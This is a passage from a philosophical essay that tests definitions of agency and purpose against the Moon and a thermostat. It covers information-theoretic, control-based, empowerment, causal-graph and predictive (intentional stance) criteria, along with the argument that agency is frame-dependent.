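The animal had only one bit of information about the food, but that bit was worth six bits of survival. If the animal also carried a thousand bits about cloud patterns, scrambling them would not affect its survival, so they would count as meaningless.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate a slightly richer case. Food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. It can eat anything in its own place or the next one along. Its information amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can already reach food in any of the three middle places, so the differences between these three don't matter. All it needs to know is whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the middle, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That comes to:

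−(2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

About 59 percent of the agent's information is meaningful. An agent with a randomly chosen target would, by the rules of the simulation, miss the food 24 percent of the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the information's total survival value at about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit of information.

One proposal is that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. Rocks score very low, because rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year. Hurricanes also score low, because a hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea under cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later. Birds that store food score high, because a bird moved to a strange forest can't find its stores and is more likely to die within the year.

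The Moon would score about zero. The main thing its state reflects about its surroundings is the direction of the Earth, because the same side always faces the Earth. If something turned the Moon to face a random direction, it would swing about for a long time but still exist.

The hurricane's low score depends on a convenient choice of time span and locations. Over an hour, almost any hurricane will survive almost anywhere. Suppose the comparison covered several days and included land and cold seas, with hurricanes over warm water and calm weather elsewhere. Scrambling would then put many hurricanes in places where they die out, so being over warm water would count as meaningful information.

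By the measure used so far, even an ice cube can score well. If ice is kept in freezers and stones in ovens, swapping the ice and stones at random melts much of the ice, so the measure counts the match between ice and freezers as meaningful to the ice. That seems wrong. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have another measure that deals with this case by scrambling only the new information a system picks up from its environment over time, such as a bacterium's readings of the sugar around it. Ice that stays in a freezer picks up nothing new, so it scores zero. This looks like the better measure of agency, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which one to use.

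They acknowledge that a scientist chooses the boundary of the system, the period, the starting conditions and the measure of survival. To make the choices less arbitrary, they propose looking for the boundary, period and starting conditions that give the highest score. With the original measure, this could make things worse, because the search might select for pairings of ice with freezers.

### Control from inside

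Babcock and McShea give the hurricane a little agency. For them, an agent is a goal-directed system that controls itself from inside. A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it gets back on course after a disturbance and can reach the same end from different starting points. Warm air rising off the ocean directs the storm from outside, and this outside direction gives it no agency. But the rotation of the whole storm also shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it, so in that respect the hurricane directs its own parts. A rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but it controls no part of itself and so has almost no agency.

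They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current is carrying one out to sea, while the other is swimming away from some noisy children. Their paths might be identical, but only the second swimmer's movement is directed by her own wants, so only her movement is an exercise of agency.

On Babcock and McShea's account, a bacterium has more agency when it swims aimlessly than when it follows a sugar gradient, because the gradient partly directs where it goes. They say this even though the aimless bacterium will eventually starve. They expect Moreno and Mossio to disagree, since aimless swimming doesn't help the cell to maintain itself. Babcock and McShea reach the same conclusion about dung beetles. A beetle uses polarised light from the sky to walk in a straight line away from a dung pile, and it loses its way if an experimenter fits it with a shield that blocks its view upwards.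 For Babcock and McShea, the lost beetle has gained agency. They accept this because they think that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, not the maximum.

*Defining Agency* treats agency as independence, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues look for activity that serves the system. Both are reasonable to study, but by the measure of independence a beetle becomes more of an agent when it can't see where it is going, which doesn't fit the ordinary idea of purpose very well.

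Babcock and McShea borrow a definition of control from Daniel Dennett, who attributes it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By this definition the Moon controls the tide, since high tides are higher when the Moon is closer. This adds little to the Moon's agency, because agency depends on control over one's own parts and the sea isn't part of the Moon. The Moon has a trace of internal control. Its gravity pulls loose rock down the walls of its craters, so a large field inside the Moon directs smaller things within it. Babcock and McShea would presumably give the Moon slightly more agency than a falling stone because of this internal control.

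### Eight criteria for causing things as a whole

Potter and Mitchell want to show that a whole organism can cause what it does, an idea they trace to Thomas Reid. One could object that the environment causes the organism's behavior, that some part of the organism does, or that all causation happens at the level of atoms. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria that together would answer all three objections. Each criterion is necessary, but an organism can meet it to a greater or lesser degree. The last column applies the criteria to the Moon.

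| Criterion | What it requires | The Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a boundary that helps keep the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | hardly |
| Persistence | lasting long enough to have effects | yes, passively |
| Endogenous activity | starting some of its own activity | very little |
| Holistic integration | parts that depend on each other too closely to be understood separately | no |
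| Low-level indeterminacy | physics at the smallest scale that doesn't fix what happens next | yes, like everything else |
| Multiple realisability | effects that depend on a large-scale pattern, not its exact details | yes, in a sense |
| Historicity | a past that shaped it to respond as it does | a past, but no selection or learning |
| Agent-level normativity | things that are good or bad for the whole system | no |

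Integration most clearly distinguishes a simple organism from the Moon. Potter and Mitchell argue that the whole bacterium causes *E. coli* to swim, not just the pathway from receptor to flagellum that textbooks describe. They point out that the pathway looks self-contained only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell steady. The cell's metabolism constantly changes how it responds to the same chemical, and its behavior also depends on acidity and temperature. Each kilogram of the Moon, by contrast, pulls on the sea independently of the others.

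Multiple realisability is less useful for distinguishing organisms from the Moon. A neuron fires when its inputs pass a threshold within a short time, and the exact timing of each input often makes no difference. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the overall pattern causes the firing, not its microscopic details. Similarly, if the Moon had the same mass but were made of different atoms, the tides would be practically the same. By the same reasoning, the Moon's mass causes the tide, not the exact arrangement of its atoms. This supports the claim that the Moon as a whole raises the tide, but it doesn't show that the Moon has a reason for doing so.

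The requirement of indeterminacy has the same drawback as Helen Steward's theory, since it makes a bacterium's agency depend on whether determinism is false. Babcock and McShea avoid this problem by holding that agency depends on control and that determinism is irrelevant. They reason that a person who throws dice may completely determine how the dice land without controlling the result.

### Where the boundary lies, and whether agency explains anything

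All of these accounts need a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and critics can object that the observer draws it. Babcock and McShea admit that the boundary is sometimes unclear. In some insect species, for example, the colony may be the agent, with each ant mainly a part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer than most, since their network of interdependent processes exists whether or not anyone observes it. But they concede that a modeller often has to choose what counts as changing the terms of an interaction and what is just part of it.

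The Moon's failure to meet the condition of interactional asymmetry depends partly on this choice of model. A model of the oceans alone can treat the Moon's distance as part of the background, so when the distance changes during the month, the Moon seems to be changing how it acts on the sea. In a model of both the Earth and the Moon, the distance is one more variable that depends on both bodies. The Moon's failure on the other two conditions depends much less on the model, because no choice of model makes the Moon's existence depend on what it does.

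Other critics, including James DiFrisco, doubt that calling organisms agents explains anything. He and Richard Gawne wrote the critique subtitled "a concept without a research program". A biochemist can describe how sugar binds to a receptor and how the signal reaches the flagellum, and it isn't obvious what is left for agency to explain.

Fulda thinks that very different living things share a pattern of behavior that a description of any one mechanism would miss. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, an amoeba hunting smaller single-celled creatures and a white blood cell pursuing bacteria through the body have almost no machinery in common, but each changes course when its prey does. He compares this pattern to viscosity. Honey, milk and water contain different molecules, but physicists use the same concept to describe how they all flow, and nobody considers viscosity unscientific because molecules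 underlie it.

The comparison with viscosity is a good one, but viscosity is an accepted concept because it gives engineers numbers they can use. Talk of agency in biology has not yet produced anything comparable. A sceptic can also point out that a complete model of the bacterium's signalling would predict what it does when the sugar moves, so the mechanism explains more than Fulda allows. Fulda's case is strongest when biologists want to compare very different organisms or don't yet know the mechanism.

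Fulda's own proposal combines two theories. He takes his description of agency from Denis Walsh's ecological account, which treats it as a pattern of behaviour in which an organism draws on a range of possible responses according to what its surroundings offer and what its goals require. He then uses Moreno and Mossio's account to explain how a physical system can produce such a pattern. Combining the two addresses his complaint that self-maintenance misses the point of purposive explanation, but the proposal has the same weakness as Walsh's account, which has no sharp line between agents and everything else.

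Even the definitions of 2025 and 2026 disagree about bacteria. Formosa and colleagues count them as agents, but *Agency as a functional kind* very likely excludes them. The disagreement is over whether a bacterium is flexible enough to be an agent. The Moon lacks this flexibility, because it responds to the sea in the same way whatever the sea does.

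## Tests that separate purpose from causal influence

A thermostat is about as simple and lifeless as the Moon, but it seems to be trying to do something. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the strip cools. When the room drops below a chosen temperature, say 20 °C, the strip touches a contact and switches on a heater. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and switches the heater off. A good test of purpose should explain why the thermostat seems more like an agent than the Moon does, even if neither is one.

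### Does the Moon sense anything?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) adds perception to the bare definition of agency. It describes an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as a robot's arms (quoted in Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, 2025). The thermostat qualifies, since its strip is a sensor and its switch is an effector.

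Whether the Moon qualifies depends on what perceiving means. The Earth stretches the Moon more when the two are closer, so the Moon's surface rises and falls by roughly ten centimetres over a month. Someone who measured this bulge could work out the Earth's distance. If perceiving something only means changing in a way that carries information about it, the Moon perceives the Earth. But then anything that isn't perfectly rigid perceives whatever pushes or pulls it, and the requirement excludes almost nothing. Miehling and colleagues repeat Barandiaran and colleagues' complaint that definitions like this one rely on undefined terms such as "sensing" and "perception".

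A stricter requirement is that a sensor can give a false reading. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the strip stays warm and the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. It makes sense to call this an error, because the strip responds to its own temperature but the thermostat's job is to control the room's temperature. The Moon can't make a similar error. If a passing star stretched it, the rock would bulge by as much as the combined pull required. Nothing the Moon does would be less successful as a result, even if we described it as mistaking the star for a closer Earth.

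Miehling and colleagues also quote another definition, from Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, which requires an agent to pursue its own agenda and to act so as to affect what it senses in the future. The Moon affects what later happens to it, because it raises tidal bulges on Earth that pull it into a wider orbit. So affecting its own future isn't enough to make something an agent under this definition. The important words are "agenda" and "so as to", which are as hard to define as purpose itself.

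Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, treats agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He defines entities, actions and perceptions mathematically but leaves goals for later work. He defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes all the other parts more probable. A soap bubble has this property, but he says it isn't an agent. The Moon probably has it too, since anyone who finds the near half of a moon can be fairly confident that the far half is there.

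### Returning to a target after a disturbance

The Moon does better on tests for error correction. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to describe purpose without mentioning minds. They took purposeful behaviour to be directed at a final condition, and argued that it requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal help reduce the remaining error. A homing torpedo uses the sound of a ship to correct its course. The thermostat also uses feedback, because the heat from the heater it switches on eventually makes it switch the heater off.

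They also distinguished active from passive behaviour by asking whether the object supplies the energy. By this test the Moon is passive when it raises the tide, but the test has the same drawback as the energy version of interactional asymmetry. They classed a soaring bird as passive too, and a thermostat doesn't supply the heater's power either.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint drops the energy requirement and asks only where a system tends to end up. He defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction. One of his examples is a team of builders working on a house, who replace a wall the next day if someone removes it overnight. Another is a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

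The Moon's orbit fails this test. Flint points out that a satellite knocked slightly off course has no tendency to go back to its old orbit, and the same is true of the Moon. But its rotation passes, because the Moon is tidally locked and the Earth's gravity turns it back after a small disturbance. Ignoring friction, the angle θ between the Moon's long axis and the direction of the Earth changes according to:

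θ″ = −(3/2)n²k sin 2θ

As before, n is the Moon's orbital rate and k, about 0.00023, measures how lopsided its mass is. The turning effect disappears at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, but only 0° and 180° are stable. The Moon is therefore like a marble on a circular track with two dips on opposite sides, resting in the one that keeps the familiar face towards the Earth.

The equation also gives the size of the push needed to turn the Moon out of its locked orientation. The Moon swings past 90° if its rotation rate differs from its orbital rate by more than n√(3k), or about 2.6 percent. Its equator turns at only about 4.6 metres per second, so a change of about 12 centimetres per second would be enough. The basin of attraction is very large if the target is "one end of the long axis points at the Earth", since friction would eventually settle the Moon one way round or the other, but it is surprisingly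 small if the target is "this particular face points at the Earth".

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, but he doesn't say that every optimizing system is an agent or contains one. He applies the term "optimizing system" to the ball and the valley together, so he would presumably apply it to the Moon and the Earth together. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. In the Moon's case, the obvious answer is that neither is the agent.

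### Several routes to the same end

Babcock and McShea look for two properties in a goal-directed system, usually called persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same end in different ways). But a marble in a bowl has both properties if starting from different places counts as reaching an end in different ways.

We could require the system to find another way when something blocks the usual one. The psychologist William James illustrated this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but press against a card placed in between. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but he finds a way round or over a wall. Flint makes a similar point by adding a robot to the valley. The ball stops at a barrier when left alone, but a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom will move it past the barrier.

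The Moon behaves like the filings. If a clamp held its long axis 10° away from the direction of the Earth, gravity would keep twisting it against the clamp and nothing else would happen. The thermostat compensates for an open window by keeping the heater on longer. But if someone unplugs the heater, the thermostat just keeps its contact closed for as long as the room is cold, because it has no other way to warm the room. A strict requirement of plasticity therefore excludes the thermostat as well as the Moon and the marble.

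Even the strict requirement isn't reliable. When a landslide blocks a river, water collects behind it until it spills over the lowest point, and the river reaches the sea by a new route. Few people would say the river was trying to reach the sea. So flexibility about routes isn't sufficient for purpose. It is still good evidence of purpose in things like cats, which will sometimes walk away from their food to reach the door that leads to it.

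The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested checking whether the correction is independent of the disturbance. It isn't when we push a marble up the side of a bowl, because the marble's new position automatically produces a force back towards the bottom. In a heated room it is, because a fall in temperature doesn't by itself switch on a heater. If we disconnect the thermostat, the correction stops, even though the room, the heater and the cold weather are unchanged. The Moon has no part we could disconnect to stop it from turning back. We would have to change its shape or remove the Earth.

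This is close to Frankfurt's requirement that whatever explains a disturbance shouldn't also explain the adjustment. It also fits our reactions to the river, which has no separable part that keeps it on course. But "separable" is a matter of degree. A candle has a removable wick that regulates the flame, yet most people would hesitate to say that the flame has a goal.

Flint also suggests asking whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a tiny change to it would give it a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial can change its target from 20 °C to 22 °C, although the dial is a very small part of the system that heats the house. To make a different part of the Moon face the Earth permanently, we would have to move a lot of rock. Flint treats retargetability as one way to compare optimizing systems, not as a requirement for purpose. A tree is hard to retarget because we would have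 to change the genes in all its cells, but it seems more purposeful than a thermostat.

### Counting the Moon's actions

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It estimates how much difference a system's choice of action can make to what happens next. Mathematically, it is the channel capacity from the system's actions A to the later state S:

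E = max I(A; S)

Here I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about the action by looking at the later state. The maximum is over all the ways of dividing probability among the available actions. If each action reliably leads to a different state, the maximum is log₂ of the number of actions.

A thermostat can turn the heater on or off. If the room is noticeably warmer after an hour with the heater on than with it off, the thermostat's empowerment over that hour is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a faulty connection reverses the signal 10 percent of the time, the later temperature indicates less reliably what the thermostat did, and its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. Over two hours there are four possible sequences of on and off. If only the total hours of heating matter, these produce three different temperatures, so the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

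Empowerment measures how much the outcome varies with the action. The Moon has only one available action, pulling with the gravity its mass gives it, and it can't pull less hard or stop. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 1 = 0 bits. It stays at zero over longer periods, because repeating the same action every hour for a year is still only one possible sequence. A much larger moon that raised catastrophic tides would also have zero empowerment, because it too would have only one action.

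Treating the Moon's positions as actions gives it too high an empowerment score. The tide in a harbour depends on where the Moon is, so if "being overhead" and "being on the horizon" counted as two actions, each would produce a different tide and the Moon would seem to have 1 bit of empowerment. Counting its position at every hour of its orbit as a separate action gives about 655 actions. If each produced a distinguishable tide, the Moon would have about 9.4 bits, far more than the thermostat. Using minutes instead of hours could raise the score further without any change in the Moon.

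It is a mistake to count the positions the Moon will occupy during a month as options available to it, because its earlier motion determines where it is at each moment. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) deliberately includes this kind of mistake as a check on the calculations. In a small simulated world, an outside schedule makes something happen at fixed times. Wrongly modeling the schedule as the system's own choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, while correctly modeling it as part of the surroundings gives 0. Tsiokos also confirms that a system with only one action has 0 empowerment over any length of time.

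But the same objection applies, less obviously, to the thermostat. If the room is at 18 °C and the setting is 20 °C, a working thermostat can only turn the heater on. We get its score of 1 bit only by asking what would happen if something made it turn the heater off. If we include the temperature and the thermostat's mechanism in the starting conditions, it has one available action and its score is also zero. If determinism is true, even a person would score zero once the starting conditions included every detail of her brain.

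People who use empowerment avoid this result by deciding in advance which variable counts as the action and then treating it as free. That is reasonable when they already know the system is an agent, such as a robot whose movements an engineer can program. But it makes empowerment not much use for discovering whether something is an agent. Rovelli's measure of choice doesn't treat the action as free, and it is zero for a working thermostat as well as for the Moon.

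Empowerment doesn't measure purpose either. Someone who flips light switches at random in an empty building has many bits of influence over the lights but needn't care which ones are on. Tsiokos says that his results don't establish anything about goals or consciousness. He also requires a system to have the resources to carry out its actions, so a thermostat in a power cut would lose its empowerment even if its switch still moved. That requirement seems right for a measure of influence but wrong for a measure of purpose, because people often have goals that they can do nothing to achieve.

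### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues propose a more direct test of purpose. They define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A company that sets prices to make a profit probably would adjust them if its customers started to care more about price.

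Their main example is a mouse standing on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It ends up where it intended to go 75 percent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30, so it should go right. Suppose an experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has been able to learn about the change will start going left.

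In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Kenton and colleagues draw one set of arrows for what happens on a single occasion and another for the mechanisms, which are the rules that connect each variable to its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. Arrows lead from the slipperiness and the usual location to the mouse's way of choosing, because the mouse would choose differently if either changed. The table gives the same kind of graph for the Moon and the thermostat.

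| System | What happens on one occasion | Arrows between mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | choice → position → cheese | ice → way of choosing; location of cheese → way of choosing |
| Moon | Moon's distance → stretching → tide | none |
| Thermostat alone | temperature → switch → later temperature → comfort | none |
| Thermostat with its designer | temperature → switch → later temperature → comfort | effect of heater → switching rule; preferred temperature → switching rule |

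The Moon's causal graph resembles Kenton and colleagues' example of a system with no agents, in which one thing causes a second, which causes a third. The rule by which the Moon pulls on things would stay the same even if the seas drained away, or if water somehow moved away from the Moon instead of towards it.

Kenton and colleagues also check whether a system's response would stop if its actions no longer affected the outcome. A mouse that got the same amount of cheese wherever it went would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was. This check addresses the objection that the Moon responds to the effects of its own pull. With more friction in the oceans, the tides would push the Moon outwards faster, and after millions of years it would be further away and pull less hard, which might look like a very slow adjustment. But if something else raised the same bulges in the sea, they would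 still pull the Moon outwards, because its response depends on the bulges and not on whether it can influence them.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would work this way, they would have built a thermostat that turned it on when the room was hot. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

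This fits the suspicion that a thermostat's purpose belongs to somebody else. It may also apply to bacteria. If sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations natural selection would favour bacteria that swam away. A bacterium might therefore pass the test only if we include its evolution.

The Moon still fails the test when its origin is included. Most astronomers think it formed from debris after a planet-sized body struck the young Earth. That collision would have produced the same Moon even if the Moon were going to affect the tides completely differently, because nothing in its history selected it for that effect.

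Miehling and colleagues base their definition on this one, but apply it only to the finished device. They require an agent to act towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when this relationship changes. They accept that the thermostat acts towards an objective in a simple, reactive way, but exclude it because it has no model of what heating does and never changes its rule. On their account, a person, a robotic gripper that learns from failed attempts, and a large language model all have some degree of agency.

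*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation can be drawn as a graph with or without separate mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent in one graph but not in the other. This is a serious problem for a procedure that is supposed to discover agents, but less serious for the informal question behind it, since we can find out whether a mouse changes its behaviour without agreeing on how to draw the graph.

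### Is it easier to predict as an agent?

Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute mental states to a thing wherever this helps to predict it. This idea is part of a larger scheme of predictive strategies, or stances. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. In the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

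The intentional stance is useful for predicting what people will do. If a friend wants to catch the 8:15 train and believes the station is ten minutes away, we can predict that she will leave home by about 8:05 without knowing anything about her neurons. The stance is useless for many other things. Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without it.

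The hypothesis that the Moon wants to be near the Earth but is afraid to come closer doesn't tell us how long an orbit takes or when the next eclipse will be. To get these right, we would have to add that the Moon wants to move exactly as Newton's laws predict, and those laws give the same predictions without the desire.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that connects what goes in with what comes out, while an "agent" does whatever best achieves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and G its probability if the system is an agent. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

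P(agent) = G / (G + D)

Each kind covers many possible explanations, so D and G are averages over them. One of the methods gives simpler explanations more weight, halving an explanation's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the simplest device and the simplest agent both predict a system's behaviour perfectly, but the agent takes 20 more bits to describe, the odds favour the device by about a million to one (2²⁰).

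We treat a falling stone as a device rather than an agent because physics explains its motion more simply than a goal does. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola when someone throws it. Newton's laws explain both the fall and the parabola. The same reasoning applies to the Moon, and Orseau and colleagues use planets orbiting a star as their first example of things that people find easier to explain physically.

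The thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, and if they also predict its behavior equally well, the probability that it is an agent is about one half. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance.

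They tested their method on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world wants to reach one of the balloons, while a device reacts only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. The table gives results for five paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. The odds in the last column are calculated from the difference between the scores.

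| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

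The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence of a goal. The path that changed direction looked like an agent's only if Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scored 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation.

The result for running in circles depends on which goals the simulation allowed, so it can't simply be applied to the Moon. The only goals available to the simulated agents were to reach balloons. But a security guard walking round a building goes in circles on purpose, and if "keep going round" had been a possible goal, the agent explanation would have done much better. The case against the Moon being an agent is stronger than this result, because gravity predicts the Moon's path in great detail and no simple goal does.

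Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, there isn't enough behaviour for either explanation to be simpler. Orseau and colleagues also look only at what the system actually does, so they might mistake an accident for a purpose, as with the rock that fits the pipe, and watching the rock for longer won't correct that mistake unless somebody changes the pipe.

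The two approaches also disagree about AlphaGo, a program that beat leading human players at the board game go. It includes a network that suggests a move for a given position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot, so they would treat it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would probably not, because the network stopped changing when its training ended. If someone reversed the rules so that the loser won, it would keep making the same moves. They would say the agent is the training process, which would have produced a different network under the reversed rules.

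### Agency that depends on the frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that nothing is an agent in itself. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can measure it only relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe the system. They divide the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four requirements: an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what happens. They then argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice.

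Their argument about boundaries uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone feels her way across a dark room with a stick, we can treat the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, we can say a thermostat consists of just the strip and the switch, or we can include the heater or even the designer. Their argument about the source of an action relies on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables in the graph.

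Goals are the most difficult requirement because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal could have the goal of sending that signal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Research that tries to infer goals from behaviour faces a mathematical version of this problem. If a system gets a reward of zero whatever it does, all its actions are equally good, so this "goal" fits any behaviour. To rule out such goals, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

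Whether a thermostat adapts also depends partly on what we count as adaptation. It changes its output when the temperature changes, but it follows the same rule every time, so it adapts only if a change in output is enough. Since agency requires all four conditions and each depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

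A realist about agency thinks that some things have purposes however we describe them. She can agree that a measurement needs a frame. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the track or to another train, but once we have chosen, there is a fact about how fast it is going. Tsiokos makes a similar claim about his measures, which depend on the period and on which features of the world count as outcomes. He says that these choices specify what he is measuring and aren't an arbitrary effect of the observer.

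She can then point out that a choice can be necessary without being arbitrary. We don't have to take seriously a rock's goal of convincing people that it is a rock, because nothing the rock could do would count as failing. A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 °C, and an engineer can find out why. Dennett made a related argument about people, imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. He said they would miss a real pattern in our behaviour if they didn't also see us as having beliefs and desires, so although taking the intentional stance is a choice, the person who takes it doesn't decide whether it works.

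Abel and colleagues could answer that "ignore goals that a thing can't fail at" and "prefer descriptions that work" are themselves principles, and so part of a frame. This is true, but it makes frame-dependence much less surprising, because scientists in every field use principles like these to choose between theories that fit the same data. If relying on them makes agency depend on a frame, then so does the claim that the Moon has a core, which seismologists infer from how vibrations travel through it.

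The realist's best evidence is that some verdicts don't change with the frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible choices of variables sometimes give different answers about the source of an action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. A thermostat illustrates both claims, because reasonable people can include its designer or leave her out, and their answers will differ. Whether the Moon is an external agent in Rovelli's sense also depends on the description, but changing the description changes only the Moon's role in a calculation. Giving the Moon a purpose requires a much less reasonable choice, such as counting its future positions as options or accepting a goal that a marble would also have.

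So Abel and colleagues seem to be right about borderline cases but too quick to generalise from them. A coastline has no exact length, because the measurement depends on the length of the ruler, but Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's with any sensible ruler. Similarly, there may be no single correct answer about whether a thermostat is an agent, even though there is one about the Moon. The table gives each test's result under its most natural interpretation, and the choice most likely to change that result.

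| Test | Moon | Thermostat | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds in a way that carries information | passes | passes | requiring a use for the information |
| Can have a false reading | fails | passes | denying that the thermostat has a job of its own |
| Returns to a target | rotation passes, orbit fails | passes | which feature we treat as the target |
| Finds another way when something blocks the first | fails | fails | adding a second heater that starts if the first one fails |
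| Has a correcting part that we could disconnect | fails | passes | how separate the part has to be |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | what we count as an available action |
| Changes its rule if its actions have new effects | fails | fails alone, passes with its designer | whether we include the process that made it |
| Easier to predict as an agent | no | about even | which goals and mechanisms we compare |
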